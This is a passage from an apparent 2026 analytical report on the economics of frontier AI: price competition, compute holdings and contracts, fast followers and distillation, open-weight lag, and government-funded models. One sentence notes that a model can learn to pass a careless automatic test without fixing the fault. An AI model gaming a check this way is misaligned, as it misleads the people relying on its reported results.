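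Others have predicted almost the opposite problem. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that competition from open-weight models pushes prices down to marginal cost, and that billions spent on training have given developers no lasting advantage. Narayanan and Kapur reach a similar conclusion from a standard result in economics, the Bertrand paradox. If companies sell the same product, each has reason to undercut the others until the price only just covers the cost of serving a customer, which leaves nothing to pay for F, however large the company is. They think the market for frontier models comes unusually close to these conditions because it has at least three similar suppliers with similar costs, and very little stops customers from switching.

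### What happened in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the early leader, did not keep its position. Korinek and Vipra report that products based on its models, including Microsoft's, took 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion, whereas OpenAI had reported about $24 billion in March. Peterson (2026) gives these figures in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* but warns that the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), three major companies were selling model access to businesses in April 2026.

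Customers on OpenRouter readily switch models because they only need to change one short piece of text in their software. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue there halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from other developers take four fifths of the lost share. GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18% of revenue and then fell below 1% within a year of its launch.

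A model's income does not always fall when its market share does. The market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than before. How quickly share falls also depends on the type of work. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not fall in translation.

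Prices for a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money. Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale, and those models lose customers instead. Prices at the frontier have not fallen to marginal cost either. If they had, serving customers would use up nearly all of a developer's revenue. Serving customers took about two thirds of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship, but at most 18% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Narayanan and Kapur expect any pricing power from the current shortage of computing to disappear as companies build more data centres. That may well happen, but for now the best models are different enough, or scarce enough, to earn a good margin.

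Because each model quickly loses its value, a challenger can win customers with one better model but must then pay for another within months. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model loses 96% of its value in a year, while the capability that established developers carry into their next models loses only 40% to 50%. This advantage can keep the same few companies at the front even though each of their models is soon overtaken.

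OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to leave, and its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. Narayanan and Kapur think developers will try to keep those companies through products that remember past work, store company documents and become part of daily routines. A business that has reorganised itself around such a product can't replace it as easily as it could replace a model. Developers have not yet shown that this works. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots did little to keep customers from leaving, and Peterson cites reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts.

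Investors seem to be betting on more durable profits. In 2026 they valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson calculates that to justify these valuations, the two companies would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years' time, if they keep 25% of it as cash and investors want a 15% annual return. About three quarters of the value would then come from profits after the tenth year. If the companies keep 40% and investors want a 10% return, $733 billion would be enough. Investors may be wrong, but companies that sold an interchangeable product at cost would be worth far less.

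The evidence points to an unsettled oligopoly, in which a few companies share the frontier, their order keeps changing, and many cheaper competitors follow. It could still become a monopoly if one developer's models speed up its own research much more than its rivals' do. It could also settle into a stable group of three or four if products make it hard for customers to switch, or if growth slows and the weaker companies can no longer pay for the next model.

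This makes some parts of Vipra and Korinek's proposal more convincing than others. Price caps are hard to justify while prices for the same capability fall by 70% a year. The case for requiring reliable service and equal treatment is stronger, because a hospital that has built its records system around one model may be unable to switch quickly even if there are three suppliers. Without raising prices, a developer can also favour its own applications by giving competing ones worse access to its model, which is the main concern of *The Inference Bottleneck*.

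### A public developer with few users

A state that sets up its own developer has to pay the fixed cost too, but will probably have far fewer customers. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) states the condition under which a commercial supplier trains a model:

(price − serving cost) × lifetime use ≥ training cost

The supplier in this paper sells to many regions, so no single small region affects its decision. A national developer that works mainly for its own country's ministries, schools and hospitals would have to recover all its costs from one region.

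In the example at the start of this section, a developer with sales of $1.6 billion has $1.36 billion left after serving costs. It needs $10 billion for development, so it falls $8.64 billion short every year. It could spend less and accept a weaker model, but customers who are free to choose would go elsewhere. The government could raise sales by ordering public bodies to use the model anyway, but officials and doctors would have to work with a worse tool.

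A company would give up at this point. A government might continue, because it can count benefits that no customer pays for. If B is the yearly value of those benefits, the project is worthwhile when

(1 − c)q + B ≥ F

In the example, B must be at least $8.64 billion a year.

Security could be a large part of B. A provider can withdraw access unilaterally, and Vipra and Korinek warn that this could be catastrophic for businesses that depend on it. Losing access could also be catastrophic for a tax office or a hospital. A government might pay for its own model as insurance, much as it pays for grain reserves it hopes never to use.

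The public-benefit argument rests on the fact that one person's use of a trained model doesn't reduce how much others can use it. Korinek and Vipra point out that the best price for society to put on the model itself is therefore zero. A company that gives its weights away must recover F another way. A state can pay for development out of taxes, as it does for basic research, and let universities and local firms adapt the model, perhaps for languages that commercial developers neglect.

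Both benefits are easy to overstate. Several companies already give away capable open-weight models, so only what the state's model adds to them should count towards B. The model has value as insurance only if it is good enough to use when the state loses access to foreign models, so the state would have to keep paying most of F every year.

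## What do the leading developers have that a newcomer cannot quickly buy?

A government or rich investor willing and able to pay the fixed cost would still start behind. The leading developers have chips already running, contracts for more, software written around those chips, and people who have trained frontier models before. A newcomer can buy some of this within months, but some of it takes years.

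### Compute in hand

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
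| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

In May, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, so the update changed little. The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either company could have had the most.

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI filled each year's new capacity with the mix of chips Nvidia was then selling, after a delay of up to about two quarters. It divided the capacity by the power a server draws per chip to get the number of chips, then used their peak speeds to convert that number into H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the price of a chip-hour,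 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic, its competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, but about half went to its cloud business and some of the rest to jobs such as recommending videos. Outsiders have to guess how much went to DeepMind, its frontier laboratory.

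Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of those running. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

That leaves some compute for a newcomer, but a shrinking share. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% of the total between them and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

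### Public and private supercomputers

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each a single site with AI chips and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system at the time. Companies' share of these systems' total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belongs to projects with both public and private owners or funding.

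During this period, the speed of the best public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the best company systems grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, company systems become about eight times faster relative to public ones over six years. In 2019 the fastest system was Summit, at an American government laboratory, whose hardware cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. El Capitan, the fastest public system, cost $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's speed.

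The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, because companies seldom announce what they install. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines, so the private share is probably even higher than 80%. Universities can use chips they don't own by renting them from a cloud company, but few can afford more than a few thousand, even briefly.

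### Why a late buyer has to wait

In 2025 the scarce parts of an AI chip were its fast memory and the packaging that joins the memory to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were heading for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of that year.

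Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), but it admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the $5 billion of compute Anthropic bought at short notice in the third quarter helped push its compute bill from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. A newcomer would have to buy all its compute on such short-notice terms or wait for it.

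Electricity may take the longest to secure. Pilz and colleagues expected power to limit growth before chips or money did. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year. They require Anthropic to pay even for unused capacity and to cover fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's electricity contract. A power company wants such terms before it builds, because a gas plant beside a data centre has few other customers. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, so the 20-year contracts will outlast several generations of chips.

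Suppliers also need to believe that the customer will pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it uses none of the capacity. A landlord or cloud company can borrow against such a promise only if lenders trust the company that made it. Anthropic's own customers have promised far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers large customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum spending. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

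Even a newcomer with enough money can't buy what it needs if the seller's government forbids the sale. Chinese companies, for example, cannot freely import the best American chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

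### Control by contract

What developers call their own compute is often compute they control by contract. Cloud companies own nearly all the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than six times as much as at the end of 2025.

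Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a contract can provide computing capacity quickly but can also be fragile. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The first capacity arrived the same month. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025.

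Later agreements raised the bill to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so Anthropic could lose some of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Most of its conditional contracts for other capacity begin to matter only after September 2027. Ending the agreements would hurt SpaceX too, since more than a third of its third-quarter revenue came from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. But SpaceX also trains competing models and might want the chips back.

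Anthropic has a similar problem with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. Anthropic has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct, which will give it dedicated data centres. It still leases the chips for them, and other companies provide the buildings and power and run the sites. Anthropic commits to a building early and chooses the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. The first site opened in 2026.

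A newcomer therefore doesn't have to own a data centre or a chip factory. It can rent computing capacity if it can pay and finds someone with enough to spare. SpaceX had so much to spare because xAI had built the capacity for its own models. At the end of 2025, xAI had over 600,000 H100-equivalents, more compute than almost anyone, but chips alone had not made it a leader. Five months later, it was renting out its first large data centre to a competitor with much greater demand.

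### Software, custom chips and data

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Code written for one type of chip often runs badly or not at all on another, because the chips differ in their instructions, their memory and how they connect to each other. Engineers have to rewrite the most demanding parts for each type, check that the model still gives the right answers, and measure where each job runs most cheaply. Anthropic's "proprietary orchestration layer" then sends each job to a suitable chip at one of its suppliers. Anthropic says this software took years of heavy investment.

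The software saves money and improves Anthropic's bargaining position with suppliers. A developer that can use only Nvidia's chips has to wait when they run short, whereas Anthropic can take whatever is available. This flexibility seems to be rare. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform in May 2026. Many leading American and Chinese developers had trained on Nvidia chips, but few besides Google had used TPUs. However, the study relied on what developers chose to publish and did not include closed models.

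Custom chips are another advantage for the companies that design them and for their closest customers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic has committed to Amazon's Trainium chips for a decade. Amazon's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, says they are significantly cheaper for the same work.

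Some outside evidence suggests he is right. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference. So could growth late in the year, which would have raised Anthropic's year-end capacity without adding much to its bill for the year.

Data is easier to get, because much of it is on the open internet and outside firms will prepare more for any developer that pays. Practice environments for post-training take more work, and a developer needs large numbers of them in many fields. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a software project with a known fault, the tools a programmer would use, and an automatic test of whether the model's repair works. If the test is careless, the model learns to pass it without fixing the fault.

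A newcomer can order these too, but it has no strong model whose failures it could study to decide which ones to order. The leaders can also learn from their customers' requests. If customers refuse permission, a developer can easily learn from its own staff instead, since researchers who use coding agents all day leave a record of expert work.

### People and organisation

Developers use most of their R&D compute for experiments, so their results depend heavily on who chooses the experiments. A company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once, but it would still have to decide which promising results from small models will hold in a model a hundred times larger. Researchers who have seen such results fail to hold can judge this better, and companies rarely publish their failures.

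A large run also needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. When a chip or cable fails, they have to find the fault, replace the part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. A subtler fault may slowly spoil the model without stopping the run, and recognising one takes experience.

Meta's recent history is the best available test of whether money can buy this expertise. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay, recruited some of them in person, and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". The compute probably mattered too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and few newcomers could match its offer. About a year later, its models come close to the leaders' on some measures but have not overtaken them.

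Deciding quickly also matters when computing capacity is scarce. In about two months of spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, besides the SpaceX deal. It was using about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's founders have lasting control through a special share class. A small group can therefore commit the company to contracts of this size, which could also turn out to be very expensive mistakes.

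### AI that does AI research

The leading developers increasingly use their own models to do research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Agents already relieve engineers of tedious work such as watching a run overnight, but people still have to write most of the difficult code.

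The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, a rate that can't last long.

OpenAI can use its own models for what they cost to run, while a newcomer would pay OpenAI the list price of $600,000 per researcher for the same use, less any discount. Serving models cost Anthropic at most 18 cents per dollar of sales in early 2026. If OpenAI's cost were 18 cents, it would spend about $108,000 per researcher. The advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because OpenAI could have sold the same computing to a customer.

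Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if the bet fails. Even if it succeeds, experiments will still take time to run on chips. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, an AI that does everything else ten times faster would shorten the project by only 45%. Faster research would also make compute more valuable, because researchers would have more ideas to test.

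Competitors can also rent Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra for their own research. A leader keeps this advantage only while its staff have a better model than competitors can rent, or while it can afford to use far more of the same model.

### Which advantages last

An existing stock of chips quickly loses importance. AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 had more computing power than OpenAI's whole stock at the end of 2025. A newcomer that could get a good share of next year's chips would lose little by not having last year's. The leaders' contracts for future chips and power are harder to match because they reserve capacity that does not exist yet.

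Knowledge spreads despite secrecy. Researchers who change employers remember which ideas worked, and competitors can learn from published papers and from a model's answers. But departing researchers leave behind the code, the records of failed experiments and the colleagues who know how to use them, so a newcomer usually has to hire a team and give it time to write its own code and run its own experiments.

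The advantages also depend on one another, and this may be the greatest obstacle. Good researchers want plenty of chips. Suppliers reserve chips for customers with a large income, and a developer earns that income by selling a good model, which takes good researchers. Google and Meta could pay for everything at once with advertising profits, and xAI with its owner's money. A newcomer without such backing would have to persuade researchers, suppliers and customers to commit at about the same time, each relying on the others to do so.

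## How close have cheaper and publicly funded projects come to the frontier?

In January 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 6 × 10^24 calculations for Kimi K2.5 and about 66 × 10^24 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but it suggests that Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the training compute. xAI probably used far more compute than either company to train Grok 4, which scored 147.

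A developer like Moonshot is a *fast follower*. It reproduces frontier advances later and at lower cost.

The strongest case against the need for scale is that followers are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and now agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Each era began when a leading company made an advance that others then worked out and copied. Open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model in each new era as they had in the one before. If that continued, a government could get almost any new ability cheaply by waiting a few months.

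However, three eras give only two such halvings, and matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the newest one. Cloutier and colleagues also chose different tests for each era, partly by personal taste. They think the trend is less threatening to the leaders than it looks.

### How followers save

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models, which means training on their answers.

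DeepSeek is the best example of a cheaper project that invented new methods. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which avoids most of the calculations. DeepSeek also compressed the model's record of the text it has already processed, so serving each user takes less memory. In another of its methods, the model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average, so DeepSeek doesn't have to train a second model to evaluate the answers.

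A shortage of chips encourages companies to invent more efficient methods, but the leaders also have talented researchers, and more compute for their experiments. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, and when DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI can use it too. Epoch AI therefore doubts that invention favours the smaller companies.

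Copying lets a follower avoid approaches that don't work. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, several other companies produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 calculations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

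Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, probably saves the most. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. Another with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 29%, so a model can be too small to learn what the larger model can do.

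Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. The savings are larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and a developer still needs its own practice tasks to teach a model to reason well across many fields. A leading company can prevent others from distilling its best model by letting only its own staff use it.

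### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, this would take about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $5.576 million. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and American technology shares fell sharply, many people took this figure for the whole cost of building a frontier model.

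The cost DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If final runs took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, its R&D compute for V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the servers DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund, had cost about $1.6 billion.

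DeepSeek reported an even smaller figure in a *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. Teaching the model to reason had cost $294,000, again at $2 an hour. But R1 started from V3, so a newcomer would have to pay for V3 first.

The saving was still real. At rental prices, GPT-4's final training run in 2022 probably cost about $80 million, around fourteen times as much as V3's, and V3 was the better model. A government that read the reports carefully would have learned that a skilled team with thousands of chips could repeat a recent advance cheaply, but not how to assemble such a team or make the next advance.

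### How far behind are open-weight models now?

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag:

lag = date of comparison − first date on which a closed model reached the open model's score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days on an index of general ability. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag. The calculation also leaves out models that the leaders have built but not released.

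Moonshot's result is better than most. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024. Raschka's figures show no steady improvement since then.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had extended the falling trend in the lag on a similar index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December, the day of Raschka's comparison. He doubted this projection because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months.

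In October, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index of cyber tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

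The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers four of the same fields. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a spatial reasoning test in which models have to understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

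| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics | About 6 months |
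| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same four fields and abstract reasoning | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about two months behind, but CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models were a few points apart.

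A government that wants to know whether an open-weight model is good enough should therefore test the model on the government's own unpublished work. Epoch AI ran this kind of test with 11 tasks from its staff's jobs. No model was reliable enough to replace the staff, but the open-weight models had trouble even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the closed models did best.

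### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

If the length of task the leading model can complete doubles every d months, and open-weight models stay L months behind, the leading model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open-weight model can.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind would manage tasks of about 7 hours. After one more doubling, the figures would be 24 and 14 hours, and the difference would have grown from 5 hours to 10 with no change in the lag. If closed models began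 to double every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also finds that open-weight models have been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If that lasts, the lag will shrink. Some later measurements show the lag shrinking and others show it growing, so it is too early to plan on either.

Some work also has a threshold below which a model is of little use. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether it could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into attacks that let the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 never produced a complete attack, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on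 average. The three-month lag would have misled anyone who needed a complete attack, whether a criminal or a government checking its own defences.

Such an advantage may not last long. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 had an easier starting point because it worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

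Open models are usually much cheaper than closed ones for tasks that both can do. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models in each pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A tax office that sorts millions of letters gains nothing from paying for the best model if a cheap one already sorts them correctly. Frontier models are worth their price for work that cheaper models get wrong, and the amount of such work depends on the government's tasks.

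### Can followers keep paying?

Staying the same distance behind the leader also gets more expensive over time. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion a year on compute and a follower stays a few months behind on $1 billion. If the leader's spending quadruples, as Anthropic's has each year, the follower will need $4 billion to stay as close, unless its methods improve faster than the leader's.

The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. Z.ai spent about twice that amount on R&D compute alone in the year to June 2025. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times what they earned, and that neither plans to make a profit in the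 foreseeable future.

Investors have been willing to cover the difference. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can also pay for models with money from their other businesses.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers can skip the costly search for methods. If they can, they should use a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI does. The evidence is mixed, since MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Z.ai also spent only about 4% as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did in 2024. Followers still seem to experiment a lot, but on a much smaller scale.

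Z.ai has also found a cheap way to improve a model it already has. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on an index of useful tasks. That was three points below Claude Opus 5, but GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Opus 5. Z.ai will eventually have to pay for a new base model, though, and by then chips may be harder to get than money. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

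A country that relies on free models also depends on companies continuing to release them. Alibaba has kept some of its recent Qwen models closed. Meta has moved away from open weights after years of promoting them, although it says it will eventually release open versions again. Amazon, by contrast, has moved toward open weights with Ergo.

### The record of public models

Governments have paid for their own models since at least 2022. The table lists one such model from each of seven countries or groups of countries. It gives training compute in units of 10^24 calculations, using the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 of these units and GPT-4 about 21.

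| Model | Released | Public support | Training compute | Main purpose | Distance from the frontier at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France and international partners) | July 2022 | Computing time worth about €3 million | 0.4 | Open research in 46 languages | More than 2 years |
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | September 2023 | State-funded institute, cost not published | 3.8 | A leading open-weight model | 6 to 9 months |
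| EuroLLM-9B (European Union) | December 2024 | EU research grants and supercomputer time | 0.2 | All 24 official EU languages | Compared only with other small models |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan) | December 2024 | Computing through an industry ministry programme | 2.2 | Japanese and open research | About 2 years |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | CHF 20 million for the wider programme, and supercomputer time | 6.7 | Open data and more than 1,000 languages | At least 15 months |
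| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | Around January 2026 | Part of a ₩530 billion ($390 million) programme | 1.5 | Ability close to the frontier | About 11 months |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | March 2026 | About ₹99 crore ($12 million) in subsidised computing | 0.7 | 22 Indian languages | At least 13 months |

Estimates of each model's distance from the frontier are rough because they come from different tests. Stanford University's HELM comparison placed BLOOM below the original GPT-3 of 2020. Hugging Face placed Falcon between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Japan's National Institute of Informatics reported that LLM-jp-3 did better than GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests. The Swiss team found that its base model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from July 2024, which was itself at least two months behind the leaders.

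K-EXAONE and Sarvam 105B performed similarly to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had already scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, and the estimates in the table are based on that score. Sarvam chose the tests for its own comparison, so its model may be further behind than estimated.

None of these projects reached the frontier. All of them used far less compute than GPT-5, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. The Swiss team used more training compute for Apertus than DeepSeek used for R1, which came out eight months earlier and was much better at mathematics and programming. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, whereas R1 uses about a twentieth of them. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and the team left out websites whose owners had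 objected to AI training. The team also didn't train the first version to reason at length. Some of these choices served the project's aims, but in other cases a public team could have copied existing methods.

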